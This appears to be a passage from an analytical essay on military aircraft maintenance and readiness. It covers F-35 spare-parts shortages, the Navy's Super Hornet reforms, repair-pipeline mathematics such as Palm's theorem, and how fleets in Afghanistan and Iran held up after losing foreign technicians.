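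Even the data a squadron already has may depend on a distant network. DOT&E wants the F-35 program to show that a unit can fly and maintain its jets for 30 days while cut off from the network that supports ALIS. Units may well be able to do this, but the program had not demonstrated it in a test by the end of fiscal 2022. Testers had not been able to find a unit to take part, although DOT&E considered the test a high priority.

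### How the Navy got more fighters ready

If waiting is a bigger problem than work, a service should be able to raise readiness without adding many mechanics. The US Navy has done this with its main fighter, the F/A-18 Super Hornet. In October 2018, when the Navy's rate was close to 50%, Defense Secretary James Mattis set a goal of 80% mission capable for the military's fighters. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, who later led the Navy, said the service could not afford to throw "more money and people at the problem", so it looked for root causes instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Years After USAF and Navy Were Told to Up Fighter Readiness*.

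The Navy borrowed much of its method from airlines. Seapower's *Naval Aviation Achieves Readiness Target, Shifts Focus to Sustainment* describes changes in squadrons, workshops, depots and the supply system. The Navy kept fuller records on each aircraft and tried to fix problems before they grounded it. NAVSUP Weapon Systems Support's *NAVSUP WSS MOC/AOG instrumental in F/A-18 readiness* (2021) describes a maintenance operations center in Norfolk, Virginia, which began as a pilot program with experts from across naval aviation. The center included a team for "aircraft on ground", an airline term for an aircraft that cannot fly until someone fixes a particular problem. One group could now see which jets were grounded and direct parts and people to them.

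In September 2019 the Navy passed its goal, with more than 341 Super Hornets and 93 Growlers, the electronic warfare version, ready to fly (Gahagan 2019, *Naval Aviation Focuses on Maintaining Readiness*). The depots helped by returning jets sooner. They had typically taken 120 to 150 days per aircraft, and Seapower's *FRCs Get Hornets Back in Action Quickly* reports that they halved that time. Squadrons shortened special inspections by more than 40%, according to the U.S. Navy.

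The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The Navy measured its 80% against its "primary mission" inventory, not every aircraft it owns. For Super Hornets that inventory was at most about 430 jets, so a rise from 50% to 80% would mean roughly 130 more working jets. The Navy credits the reforms with around 90. The two figures probably have different starting dates or cover different aircraft, but even 90 more working fighters is a substantial gain.

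The Navy had 330 more mission capable aircraft of all types in May 2021 than in about October 2018, an admiral told Seapower (2021), so it did not simply move working parts from other aircraft to its Super Hornets. The admiral said it was also setting up similar centers for patrol aircraft, helicopters and the V-22 Osprey. The gain has lasted, and the Super Hornet fleet was still at 80% in December 2024. Because the Navy changed so many things at once, it is hard to tell how much the operations center contributed.

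The Air Force dropped the 80% goal in 2020, saying that it faced different problems and that the mission capable rate was a poor guide to readiness. It still adopted many of the Navy's practices. Its logistics leaders visited the Navy's operations center in February 2025, and Miller's *ACC leads radical change to USAF fleet maintenance, management* reports that their discussions helped shape a new system at Air Combat Command, which runs most of the service's fighters.

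The new system sets a minimum number of working aircraft for each wing every day. *ACC's New Readiness Metric* (Cox, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a wing with 200 aircraft that needs 150 working but has only 100, leaving it 50 short. The wing's commander can name up to three causes, and more senior officers decide what to fix first. Air Combat Command found that percentage targets had drifted down as commanders got used to bad years, which should not happen with a target based on the wing's mission. Ryan Stillwell, a former B-1 squadron commander, warned Cox that a unit could maximize its working aircraft by hardly ever flying them. Another former commander doubted that one more report would change anything.

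By late 2026 the Air Force was going further, with a new approach to low readiness rates that Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force’s New Sustainment Plan* describes as copying the Navy. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results because the daily targets are classified and the Air Force stopped releasing its mission capable rates after 2024.

The Air Force's campaign to get more B-52 and B-1 bombers working uses a similar method and offers some early evidence. Supply staff and mechanics meet every day to discuss grounded aircraft. Sedlak (2026), in *Global Strike’s North Star Readiness Campaign bolsters operational readiness*, reports that moving a part between bases could take a week or more, but some deliveries now take two or three days. Parts problems serious enough to affect missions have fallen from more than 450 to about 160. The increase in working bombers is smaller than this drop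 of about 290, because one aircraft can have several such problems and the Air Force has far fewer than 290 bombers to repair.

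## Spare parts and repair pipelines

At any moment, many of a fleet's spares are on their way to a depot or manufacturer, under repair, or on their way back. Logistics planners call this stretch between the aircraft and the storeroom the repair pipeline. Faster deliveries can get an aircraft flying again because nobody can fit a part to an aircraft while it is in the pipeline, even though the fleet still owns it.

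Suppose a fleet owns ten spares of one kind of part, in addition to those installed in its aircraft. If six parts are in the pipeline, four are on the shelf. If twelve are in the pipeline, the shelf is empty and two aircraft are waiting for parts.

### Palm's theorem

The average number of parts in the repair pipeline is the failure rate multiplied by the time a failed part takes to come back. If a fleet has one failure every ten days and each part takes 60 days to return, six parts are away on average. The actual number varies because several failures may come close together.

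Conny Palm, a Swedish engineer who studied telephone traffic, published a theorem in 1938 that gives the chance of each possible number. Hillestad and Carrillo (1980), in *Models and Techniques for Recoverable Item Stockage*, a study by the research organization RAND, apply it to aircraft parts. If failures arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each takes an average time T to make good, the number of parts in the pipeline follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT:

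P(k parts in the pipeline) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

The number of parts in the repair pipeline depends on the average turnaround, not on how much repair times vary around it. Feeney and Sherbrooke found that this also holds when failures come in batches, in *The (S − 1, S) Inventory Policy Under Compound Poisson Demand* (1966). A depot that repairs nine parts in ten in 30 days and the tenth in 330 days has the same average pipeline as one that repairs every part in 60 days. In the first depot, the slowest tenth of repairs account for more than half of the pipeline.

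### How many spares are enough

An aircraft waits for a part only when the pipeline holds more parts than the fleet has spares. The chance that no aircraft is waiting is the sum of the Poisson probabilities from zero up to the number of spares. The table gives the results for a part that fails once every ten days.

| Average turnaround | Average number in the pipeline | Spares | Chance that no aircraft is waiting | Average number of aircraft waiting |
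|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 | 6 | 61% | 0.96 |
| 60 days | 6 | 10 | 96% | 0.08 |
| 30 days | 3 | 6 | 97% | 0.05 |
| 141 days | 14.1 | 10 | 17% | 4.3 |
| 141 days | 14.1 | 21 | 97% | 0.07 |

Six spares are enough to cover the average number of parts in the repair pipeline, but the pipeline holds more than six parts 39% of the time, which leaves the fleet short. Adding four spares would nearly eliminate these shortages. Keeping six spares and halving the turnaround from 60 days to 30 would reduce shortages slightly more. At 141 days, the F-35's average repair time in early 2023, the fleet would need 21 spares to do as well as it would with ten at 60 days.

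An aircraft needs all its parts, so the risk of a shortage grows with the number of kinds of part. If 48 kinds fail independently, each with ten spares, a 60-day turnaround and a 95.7% chance of having enough, the chance that nothing is missing anywhere in the fleet is 0.957^48, or about 12%.

That figure makes the situation look worse than it is, since one missing part grounds one aircraft and not the fleet. Hillestad and Carrillo also show how to calculate the average number of grounded aircraft. When all the parts have the same failure rate, turnaround and number of spares, their formula becomes

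aircraft grounded = N × [1 − (1 − B/N)^n]

where N is the number of aircraft, n the number of kinds of part, and B the average number of aircraft waiting for each kind. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, shortages of the 48 parts would ground about four aircraft on average if the fleet had ten spares of each, and about 37 if it had six. The 192 extra spares would therefore keep 33 more aircraft flying. The formula assumes that mechanics do not cannibalize, which would concentrate the missing parts in fewer aircraft.

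### Dividing a budget among parts

Few air forces can afford ten spares of every part. *METRIC*, a RAND study by Sherbrooke (1966), gave the US Air Force a method for dividing a fixed budget among parts and distributing those parts among bases and the depot that supports them. A journal version, *Metric*, followed in 1968. The Air Force then had about $5 billion invested in parts that it repaired instead of throwing away.

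The method minimizes the average number of backorders, meaning parts missing from aircraft at the bases. One part missing for ten days counts as much as ten parts missing for a day each. Minimizing backorders comes close to minimizing the number of aircraft waiting for parts, as long as few aircraft lack more than one part.

Sherbrooke considered maximizing the share of requests that a storeroom can fill at once, but this puts nearly all the stock at the bases, and any shortage then lasts a very long time. It can also favor the wrong part. Suppose there is money for one spare, and two parts differ only in that a base can repair one quickly while the other must go to the depot. Maximizing the share filled at once means buying the part that the base can repair, although a shortage of the other would last longer.

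To find the turnaround at each base, Sherbrooke combines the two places where repair can happen:

T = rA + (1 − r)(O + d)

Here r is the share of failures that the base can repair, A is its average repair time, O is the time to order and receive a part from the depot, and d is the average delay added by shortages at the depot. Suppose a base repairs half its failures in ten days and sends the rest to a depot that takes ten days to supply a part and 100 days to repair one. T is 60 days if the depot holds no spares and ten days if it never runs out. A spare at the depot shortens the wait for every base, while a spare at a base is available immediately but helps only that base. The method tries each possible depot stock level to find the best split of spares between the depot and the bases.

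The method then adds whichever spare most reduces the average number of aircraft waiting per dollar spent. Suppose a $400,000 part has six spares and an average of six in the pipeline, and a $100,000 part has three spares and an average of three in the pipeline. A seventh spare of the expensive part would reduce the average number of aircraft waiting by 0.39, or about 1 per million dollars. A fourth spare of the cheaper part would reduce it by 0.35, or 3.5 per million dollars, and a fifth by another 0.18, or 1.8 per million. The method selects both of those first. A sixth would reduce it by only 0.8 per million, so the expensive part comes next. Expensive parts are therefore the most likely to run short, and Sherbrooke suggests that depots repair them first.

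The number of spares to buy depends on how often parts fail, and estimates of this are poor for a new aircraft. Sherbrooke gives an example in which a part has two spares and an expected demand of one during the repair time, so an average of 0.10 aircraft are waiting for the part. If the true demand is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average rises to 0.15, although the expected demand is still one. A planner who treats a best guess as certain will therefore buy too few spares, even if the guess is right on average.

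### When a war begins

Palm's theorem holds only if repair starts as soon as a failed part arrives and failures come at a steady rate. Hillestad and Carrillo point out that repairs of many different parts share a depot's limited specialists and test sets. A depot that can repair at most one part every eight days keeps up with one failure every ten days. If heavier flying doubles the failures to one every five days, the queue grows by 7.5 parts every hundred days for as long as the heavier flying lasts, and the average repair time T, including waiting, grows too.

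A short war may end before the repair pipeline grows to its wartime average. *Palm's Theorem for Nonstationary Processes* (Crawford, 1981) extended the theorem to changing failure rates for this reason. Suppose failures triple from 0.1 to 0.3 a day when a war begins, and the depot has enough capacity to keep its turnaround at exactly 60 days. The average pipeline will eventually triple from six parts to 18. After 40 days, the length of Operation Epic Fury, it will average 14 parts, of which 12 failed during the war and two in the 20 days before it. With ten spares, about four aircraft would be waiting for parts on day 40, and about eight if the war went on past day 60.

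If repair stops altogether, failed parts keep entering the pipeline and none leave it. In the example with ten spares and one failure every ten days, about four spares are on the shelf at any time, so they would last about 40 days.

### Why the F-35 runs short of parts

The F-35 program has had trouble with λ, T and the number of spares. According to GAO, the program office found in a 2024 review of its support system that it had long underestimated how many spares the full fleet would need. Squadrons also tended to order parts only once they had run out, which adds the whole delivery time to an aircraft's wait. The American fleet grew by almost 80% between 2021 and 2025. If each jet fails as often as before, λ has grown by the same proportion, and the pipeline has grown with it.

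Repairs have been slow throughout. The average repair time fell from 172 days in 2017 to 131 in August 2020 but then rose again, according to GAO. The military's own depots averaged 72 days, and program officials said the depots were more than twice as fast as the manufacturers, which still received most of the work. Officials blamed the slow progress mainly on a lack of repair material at newly equipped workshops, a shortage that would also have delayed repairs done by robots.

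The number of F-35 parts awaiting repair grew from about 4,300 in 2019 to more than 10,000 in March 2023. Defense officials considered about 70% of these normal for the supply chain, which leaves an excess of about 3,000. The program office bought new parts instead of waiting for repairs. This kept jets flying, but a new part usually costs more than a repair, and the purchases could leave less money for equipping depots. A 2022 Defense Department analysis projected that about 75% of all F-35As could fly a mission if the depots reached their planned capacity, and about 60% if they did not.

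Different versions of the jet make shortages more likely, because a part for one may not fit another. In 2023 the depots were working on at least 14 versions. Suppose the ten spares from the earlier example are split evenly between two versions that cannot share parts, and each version has an average of three parts in the pipeline. The chance that no aircraft is waiting for a part falls from 96% to 84%, although the fleet has the same total number of spares and failures. All F-35 operators share a stock of parts, which makes shortages less likely where their versions match, because a country that runs short can use spares that another does not need.

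A spare part is also of little use if nobody knows where it is. The Defense Department has no complete record of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they are. In 2023 GAO reported about a million lost parts worth $85 million, and the department had looked into only 2% of the losses since 2018. At an average of $85 each, most were probably small items. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* that the problem has continued. Duncan (2026), in *F-35 Spare Parts*, puts the number of parts with incomplete records at 26 million, worth about $31 billion. Most of these parts may be where they should be, but poor records can leave a jet waiting for a part that sits in another storeroom and can lead the program to buy parts it already owns.

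Suppliers cannot make some parts fast enough even with full funding. In 2025 Lockheed Martin compared demand for F-35 parts with its suppliers' capacity. Capacity was sufficient for 95% of the parts and insufficient for 2%, or 48 parts, with the rest still under study. Some of the 48, such as the canopy, are among the parts that most often keep jets from flying. Some of the 95% were also in short supply, because the program had lacked the money to order enough. More money can fix those shortages fairly quickly, but the 48 parts also need new production lines or new suppliers.

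### The recovery plan

In June 2025 the F-35 program office began a recovery plan for all countries' jets, with targets of an 80% mission capable rate and a 65% full mission capable rate by 2030. The office estimates that the US services must spend $13.7 billion more than planned from fiscal 2026 through 2031. About $7.3 billion of this is for spare parts and depot repair materials, $3.1 billion is for procurement, including depot equipment, and $3.3 billion is for operations and maintenance. The plan also includes better demand forecasts and combined inspections, so that a jet is out of use once instead of several times.

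About $2.2 billion pays for the new measures, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). The remaining $11.5 billion or so covers the difference between what the services had budgeted and what it costs to sustain the F-35 fleet.

GAO calls the plan a positive step but doubts that it will meet its targets. It worries most that suppliers may be unable to deliver the parts, no matter how much the services pay. Officials from all three services told GAO they were unsure whether industry could meet the extra demand. The plan also does little to give military mechanics the technical data they lack, and the program office had written no formal plans for dealing with such risks.

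The program's funding is also uncertain. In fiscal 2026 it received over $2 billion less than the $9.8 billion it said it needed. The 2027 budget request would cover 97% of the estimated need through 2031, but Navy and Marine Corps officials warned that other priorities might limit what they could pay. The program office calculated that with two-thirds of the needed money, the gain in the mission capable rate would be about 14 percentage points smaller, which would leave the rate in the mid-60s instead of at 80%.

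The contract with Lockheed Martin also sets easier targets than the plan does. Through 2028, it pays fees to the company if missing parts keep between 24% and 38% of jets from performing their full range of missions, while the plan's goal is 15%. At 25%, about 200 American jets would be affected.

F-35 program officials expect readiness to get worse before it improves, with the first gains in late 2026 or later. The Navy improved the readiness of its Super Hornet fleet much faster, but it did so largely by removing delays, while the F-35 plan also depends on industry delivering billions of dollars' worth of additional parts.

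The Defense Department wants to pay for F-35 parts from a revolving fund, which squadrons repay as they draw parts. Managers of such a fund can order slow-to-make parts before customers have paid for them and keep rarely used parts that a company might stop stocking. The department first needs a complete inventory, and does not expect to start using the fund for the F-35 before late 2028.

### New jets and old ones need the same parts

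The F-35's engine suppliers use the same factories to make parts for new engines and for repairs. In 2024 the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, delivered all 123 engines late. Defense officials told GAO that such delays will inevitably affect repairs, and that the shortage may grow over the next several years as older engines come due for mid-life servicing.

New jets and the existing fleet compete for the same parts. Suppose the only maker of a canopy can produce 200 a year, and 150 of them go into new jets. That leaves 50 for an existing fleet of 800. If one jet in ten needs a new canopy each year, the fleet needs 80, so 30 more jets go without. The services could avoid this by buying 30 fewer new jets. If they buy all 150, the fleet grows to 950 and needs 95 canopies the next year, while the supply of spares is still 50.

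When a jet is missing only a canopy, fitting one adds a working aircraft for much less money than buying a new jet. Governments have often prioritized new aircraft over parts and repairs, including in the F-35's early years, but in 2022 the services postponed some F-35 purchases to pay for depots.

A growing robotic force would have to choose between using its motors, batteries and chips to build new machines and using them to repair old ones, unless it could also expand the factories that make these parts.

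### What 3D printing changes

3D printing builds a part layer by layer from a digital file, without a mold or special tooling. Its main advantage for repair is a shorter turnaround. A company that has stopped making a bracket may need months to set up production again, but an operator with the right file, material and printer can start at once. If printing cut the turnaround in the earlier example from 60 days to five, the average number of parts in the pipeline would fall from six to 0.5. Two spares would then be enough, 99% of the time, to keep any aircraft from waiting for a part.

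Printing also reduces the need to guess which part will fail. A storeroom at a remote base cannot hold every bracket, duct and cover, but a printer there can make whichever one breaks from the same stock of metal powder or plastic. Printing is especially useful for old aircraft such as the B-52, some of whose suppliers have gone out of business.

Many of the parts that keep aircraft grounded are harder to print. A sensor's housing may be printable, but its chips and lenses need specialized factories. A fighter canopy is poorly suited to today's printers because it is a large piece of plastic that must be strong and give the pilot a clear, undistorted view. Another F-35 part that GAO mentions is an explosive charge, which mechanics cannot repair and must replace. Metal parts that bear heavy loads often need heat treatment, machining and inspection after printing, because tiny voids in the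 metal can start cracks. A workshop without the equipment for those steps has to send the part away, which loses much of the time that printing saved.

Printing spare parts still requires technical data. Scanning a broken part gives its shape but not its alloy, heat treatment or dimensional tolerances. The printer also needs power, material, maintenance and spare parts, some of which it cannot print.

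How much printing helps a fleet depends heavily on which parts are not printed. In the example of 48 parts, suppose printing kept 40 always in stock. If the other eight had ten spares each, no part would be missing 71% of the time, up from 12% without printing. If those eight had only six spares each, no part would be missing 2% of the time.

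## How long a force lasts when its technicians leave

How long a fleet lasts after its mechanics leave depends on how often its machines fail and whether anyone remains who can move working parts from broken machines to others.

### A hundred machines and their wrecks

Suppose a force has 100 identical machines. Each runs eight hours a day and fails every 400 operating hours on average, or once every 50 days. Nobody repairs them. The formula for completing a mission, which assumes a constant failure rate, gives the number still working after *t* days:

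working machines = 100 × e^(−t/50)

Half the robots have stopped after about 35 days (50 × ln 2). The 400 hours is an illustrative round number, not one measured for any robot.

Now suppose each machine consists of ten modules, such as a motor, a battery and a camera. All ten are equally likely to fail, and each fits any other machine. A module then lasts 4,000 operating hours on average, or 500 days. A machine that stops has one failed module and nine good ones. After 35 days without repair, if the failures are spread evenly across the ten kinds, the 50 stopped machines contain 45 good modules of each kind, enough for a technician to build 45 working machines.

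Mechanics call this cannibalization: taking working parts from one machine to repair another. In the ideal case they do it as soon as anything fails. If M machines are running, M/50 of them fail each day. Ten failures use up one machine's worth of modules, so the fleet shrinks by only M/500 machines a day:

working machines = 100 × e^(−t/500)

Half the fleet is now still working after 500 × ln 2 days, or about 347.

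Over those 347 days the technicians would make about 450 swaps, or 1.3 a day. If each swap took two people four hours, the work would take 3,600 hours, roughly what two full-time mechanics could do in that time. Those two people would make the fleet last ten times as long with no new parts. The good modules in the wrecks could not be reused without them or a machine that could do the same work.

Real cannibalization keeps fewer machines running than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that technicians find every fault at once, never break a part while removing it and never encounter a cracked frame that they cannot swap. It also assumes that failures are spread evenly across the ten kinds of module. If failures are random, the scarcest kind limits how many machines can run, and half the fleet has stopped after about 280 days. A kind of module that fails more often than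 the others reduces the fleet more than this random variation does.

| Conditions | Time until half the machines have stopped |
|---|---|
| 8 hours a day, no repair | 35 days |
| 8 hours a day, cannibalization, one kind of module causes half of all failures | 69 days |
| 8 hours a day, cannibalization, random failures among ten equal modules | about 280 days |
| 8 hours a day, ideal cannibalization | 347 days |
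| 1 hour a day, no repair | 277 days |
| 1 hour a day, ideal cannibalization | 7.6 years |

The last two rows assume that parts wear out only while the machine is running.

### The Afghan Air Force in 2021

The closest real test was in Afghanistan, where the air force lost three-quarters of its contracted foreign mechanics in about two months. The United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw its troops and contractors. In January 2021, the NATO command advising the Afghan Air Force warned that without contractors, none of the force's aircraft types would stay effective in combat for more than a few months. How long each type lasted would depend on the parts in the country, the skill of its Afghan mechanics and the timing of the withdrawal, according to SIGAR (2021), the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction.

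Afghans did most of the maintenance on only one type of aircraft, the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter. The table shows their share of the work, from SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), and the number of contracted mechanics before and during the withdrawal.

| Aircraft | Share of maintenance done by Afghans, March 2020 | Contracted mechanics, April 2021 | Contracted mechanics, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
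| Mi-17 transport helicopter | 95% | not available | 66 |
| C-208 and AC-208 light planes | 40% | 41 | 12 |
| A-29 light attack plane | 30% or less | 39 | 3 |
| MD-530 attack helicopter | 30% or less | 106 | 26 |
| C-130 transport plane | 30% or less | 25 | 4 |
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 30% or less | 198 | 56 |

In June 2021 readiness fell for five of the Afghan air force's seven aircraft types. The Black Hawk fleet dropped from 77% ready in April and May to 39%, and the AC-208 fleet from 93% to 63%. The air force had only ten AC-208s, so about three stopped being ready. About 12 Black Hawks did, if the rates refer to the 33 that were usable and in the country.

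Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, said in an interview for SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* that once the contractors left, every aircraft that had battle damage or needed maintenance stayed on the ground. Within months, he said, 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded. Sadat had a motive to blame American decisions for the defeat, but the readiness figures support his account. The Black Hawk fleet had 90% of the basic-level Afghan mechanics it needed and none at the two higher levels.

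Afghanistan had trouble finding spare parts even when they were in its depots. Former officials told SIGAR that they did not know what the depots held because contractors controlled the inventory software. Once the contractors left, Afghans had almost no way to look up what they had in stock.

American officials planned to keep advising Afghan mechanics by video. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, warned that this would have limits because maintenance sometimes requires someone to be there to help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. An AI system could give a mechanic expert advice at any hour, but like video advice, it would be of limited use if nobody at the aircraft had the skill to follow it.

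### What else went wrong that summer

The contractors left in the middle of a Taliban offensive, so not all of the decline was due to their departure. American airstrikes had already fallen by 78% in 2020, and the Afghan Air Force was trying to fill the gap. By June 2021 all its aircraft types were flying at least 25% past their recommended maintenance intervals. Battle damage and accidents added to the work. The remaining contractors moved to Kabul, so an aircraft that broke down elsewhere had to reach Kabul before they could repair it.

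However, heavier flying does not explain the sudden drop very well. The air force flew 11,346 hours from April to June, almost the same as in the previous three months and fewer than in the second half of 2020. That is about 45 minutes a day for each usable aircraft. Overdue maintenance may still have grounded aircraft in June, and the quarterly total would not show whether flying surged that month.

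Comparing aircraft types gives some support to the contractor explanation. The Mi-17 met its readiness benchmark for the quarter, while the Black Hawk, A-29 and MD-530, which depended most on foreigners, all missed theirs. But the C-130 also met its benchmark, even though Afghans did little of its maintenance. The AC-208 fleet lost 30 points of readiness even though, on paper, it had more than enough qualified Afghan mechanics at every level. Either its mechanics were less capable than their qualifications suggested, or parts and heavy use mattered more for that type.

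The air force was also short of aircrews. SIGAR counted only 115 of the 193 crews it was supposed to have, excluding Mi-17 crews, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* reports that the air force had enough trained pilots. Reuters reported that assassins had killed at least seven pilots off base. A shortage of crews would reduce how much the air force could do with its ready aircraft, but would not make an aircraft unready.

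Morale and mistrust may have mattered more to the outcome of the war than any of this. Afghan soldiers suspected that Washington had made a secret deal with the Taliban. The government fell on August 15, before its air force had run down completely, so nobody learned whether the warning of "a few months" was right.

The NATO command also noticed that as contractors left, Afghan mechanics took responsibility for equipment and supplies and came to work and class more often. This delayed the fall in availability that the command had predicted. People who have relied on outside help can take on more when it ends, within the limits of their training.

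### Why the Black Hawk set the Afghans back

In 2017 the NATO command estimated that Afghans could do all the maintenance on their Mi-17s by 2019. The switch to Black Hawks, which was already under way, delayed expected self-sufficiency until at least 2030.

Afghan mechanics had worked on Mi-17s since the Soviet occupation, but very little of that expertise carried over to the Black Hawk. Cunningham and Windrem's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?* contrasts the Mi-17's dials and buttons with the Black Hawk's electronic displays. The special operations wing, a separate Afghan force, expected its Mi-17 mechanics to need about six years to convert to the Black Hawk.

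New recruits were also slow to train. A trainee first had to learn English and then took a 600-hour basic course abroad, shortened from the usual 900 hours or so. After 18 to 24 months of work with a unit, the mechanic could start intermediate training. By May 2020 the training programs had produced 151 mechanics for the Afghan Air Force, which was supposed to have 770. In late 2019 it had no qualified Black Hawk mechanics, although it had listed 152 people in those jobs a few months earlier.

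The Pentagon made the change because Russia had invaded Crimea in 2014 and sanctions had made Mi-17 parts hard to get. In June 2021 only 32 of the 56 Mi-17s were usable and in Afghanistan. The other 24 were in long-term maintenance abroad, because even the helicopter Afghans knew best relied on foreign depots for its most demanding work. The 2019 estimate therefore probably describes self-sufficiency in labor more than in parts or heavy repair.

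A force that expects to lose outside support has reason to choose machines its own mechanics can repair, even if others perform better.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran still had some of its American F-14 fighters in working order more than 40 years after it lost American support in 1979. The Shah had bought 79 of them, then among the most advanced fighters in the world, with ten years' worth of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the revolution, American technicians left and the United States imposed an embargo.

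The CIA's *Iran*, written in May 1980, predicted that at the current rate of deterioration few if any of Iran's F-14s would be airworthy after the end of the year. Mechanics were already stripping some of the jets for parts. Then Iraq attacked, and within days of the first clashes about a dozen F-14s were patrolling the border, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*.

Estimates of how many of Iran's F-14s were operational during the Iran-Iraq War differ widely. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) gives 30 out of 76 in September 1980 and 15 out of 70 in July 1984. Air & Space Magazine, which interviewed Iranian airmen, reports that Iran tried to keep about 60 operational at first, then cut back to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute, told NPR that 20 to 30 were operational during the war.

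The CIA may have missed some working aircraft, because its *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) counted aircraft in overhead images and assumed that any hidden in shelters did not work. Iranian airmen, however, had reason to present their force well. Even ten working F-14s, the low end of the CIA's range for 1984, would be far better than the 1980 forecast.

Iran used many technicians to keep its air force running after the revolution. American companies had already trained Iranians on the F-14's engines, electronics and weapons. In 1984, about 120 foreign technicians, including Filipinos and Koreans, were doing or supervising difficult maintenance across the air force. Iran also kept some of its own specialists in service against their will because it could not replace them.

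Iran had large stocks of spare parts, but Nadimi says the air force used them up quickly. Mechanics turned many F-14s into "hangar queens" that supplied parts to the rest. The CIA judged that by 1984 mechanics had taken almost all the usable parts from cannibalized aircraft, although the number of working aircraft had risen slightly in late 1983. Analysts guessed that the number rose because mechanics had become better at cannibalization or because pilots were flying with broken subsystems.

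Smuggling and copying did more over the long run. In 1984 the CIA considered F-14 parts almost impossible to buy because only the United States made them, and an Iranian project to make engine parts for the older F-4 was having little success. The next year investigators arrested eight people over allegations that F-14 parts stolen from an American aircraft carrier had gone to Iran. When the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded to keep their parts out of Iranian hands. Meanwhile Iranian engineers had learned to copy key components. Arabian Aerospace's *Iran continues to return grounded jets to airworthy status* describes Iran returning long-grounded aircraft to service 39 years after the revolution, using parts it had copied or acquired in secret.

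Commanders also tried to spare the aircraft. Before the war the air force may have flown its F-4s and F-5s at 10% to 20% of their pre-revolution rate, partly to save parts. In the calculation for 100 machines, cutting use to a fifth makes the fleet last five times as long. Real aircraft gain less, because disuse causes faults in complicated equipment, as CIA analysts warned about the F-14. During the war Iran mostly kept its F-14s at home as interceptors, away from Iraqi missiles, but some patrols lasted four to six hours.

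It is unclear whether Iran was shorter of parts or mechanics. The CIA emphasized parts, while Air & Space Magazine blames intensive flying and too few qualified mechanics for the wartime decline. Both shortages slow repairs. Routine depot work on an F-4 took two or three months before the war and four to six months by the end of 1983.

The number of flying jets also overstates how much fighting power survived. The F-14's main advantage was the long-range Phoenix missile. Iran stopped using it in 1986 because it had run out of the missile's thermal batteries, according to Air & Space Magazine. Iran could not replace the batteries, and the F-14 was much less useful without the missile.

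Iran still had about 24 F-14s in operation in 2019, according to an industry survey cited in The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019). The aviation analyst Tom Cooper believes about ten worked when the 2026 war began. Israel said it destroyed several on the ground that March, though Cooper thinks some of the targets were wooden decoys. These numbers are rough and come from different observers. But if Iran had repaired its jets only with parts from wrecked ones, it would hardly have had as many working in 2019 as during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, so it must have found another supply of parts.

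### The aircraft the Taliban repaired

American troops destroyed more than 70 aircraft before they left Kabul in August 2021, according to The Business Standard's *Taliban test repaired helicopters, planes in flyover of capital*. The Taliban still captured a small working fleet. In September, Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who track military equipment from photographs and video, listed eight MD-530 helicopters, about a dozen Mi-17s and similar Mi-8s, and four Black Hawks as able to fly. They expected that the Black Hawks would not last long without qualified technicians, but thought that wrecks at Kabul could supply parts for years. In June 2025, images showed at least one restored Black Hawk flying, according to Zona Militar.

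The Taliban's own figures may be unreliable. The Express Tribune's *Afghanistan repairs 70 military planes, helicopters damaged by US* (2022) quotes a spokesman as saying in November 2022 that the Taliban had found no working aircraft when they took power and had since repaired more than 70. The first claim conflicts with the aircraft that Mitzer and Oliemans had identified. Oryx (2022), a site that counts only aircraft it can confirm visually, listed ten transport and utility planes and 16 attack helicopters in service. An index cited in India TV News' *Afghanistan strikes ISIS bases in Pakistan* (2026) gives 34 aircraft. The index is weak evidence, but a few dozen is more plausible than 70.

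Former government technicians made much of this possible. According to RFE/RL, Taliban officials said an amnesty had brought back more than 40 pilots and technicians. Aviation Week's *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind* gives a much larger figure of about 4,300 former air force personnel. Most members of the old air force were neither pilots nor mechanics, so both figures may be right.

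Older designs also helped the Taliban, who returned to Soviet-era Antonov transports that the previous government had retired in favor of Western planes. In October 2025 their engineers put two Mi-17s and an MD-530 back into service, according to Militarnyi's *Taliban Restored Mi-17 and MD-530 Helicopters* (2025). Militarnyi's *Taliban Restores L-39 Albatros Jet and Flies It for the First Time* (2026) reports that they flew an L-39 jet trainer for the first time in November 2026. The aircraft had stood idle for about 16 years, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Οι Ταλιμπάν επανέφεραν σε πτητική κατάσταση ένα L-39 Albatros*. A grounded aircraft can therefore fly again many years later if someone has the skill and parts to restore it.

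Some aircraft lacked pilots rather than technicians. Oryx found that technicians got a captured C-130 transport through an engine test in June 2022, but that progress then seems to have stalled because the Taliban had too few qualified crews. Software that could fly the aircraft would replace the missing crews, but technicians would still be needed to get the engines running.

### Weeks, months and years

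Cunningham and Windrem, who worked for SIGAR, argue that an air force breaks down within weeks without constant support. The Afghan Black Hawk fleet fits that description, since its readiness halved in about a month while more than a quarter of its foreign mechanics were still there. The aircraft was complicated and heavily used, and few Afghans could repair it.

The Afghan fleet as a whole declined more slowly. It had 167 usable aircraft at the end of June 2021, including those in short-term maintenance. RFE/RL reports that 131 were airworthy just before the government fell. If the two figures are comparable, combat, accidents and breakdowns shrank the fleet by about a fifth in six weeks. At that rate, it would have lost half its aircraft in a little over four months, close to the January 2021 warning.

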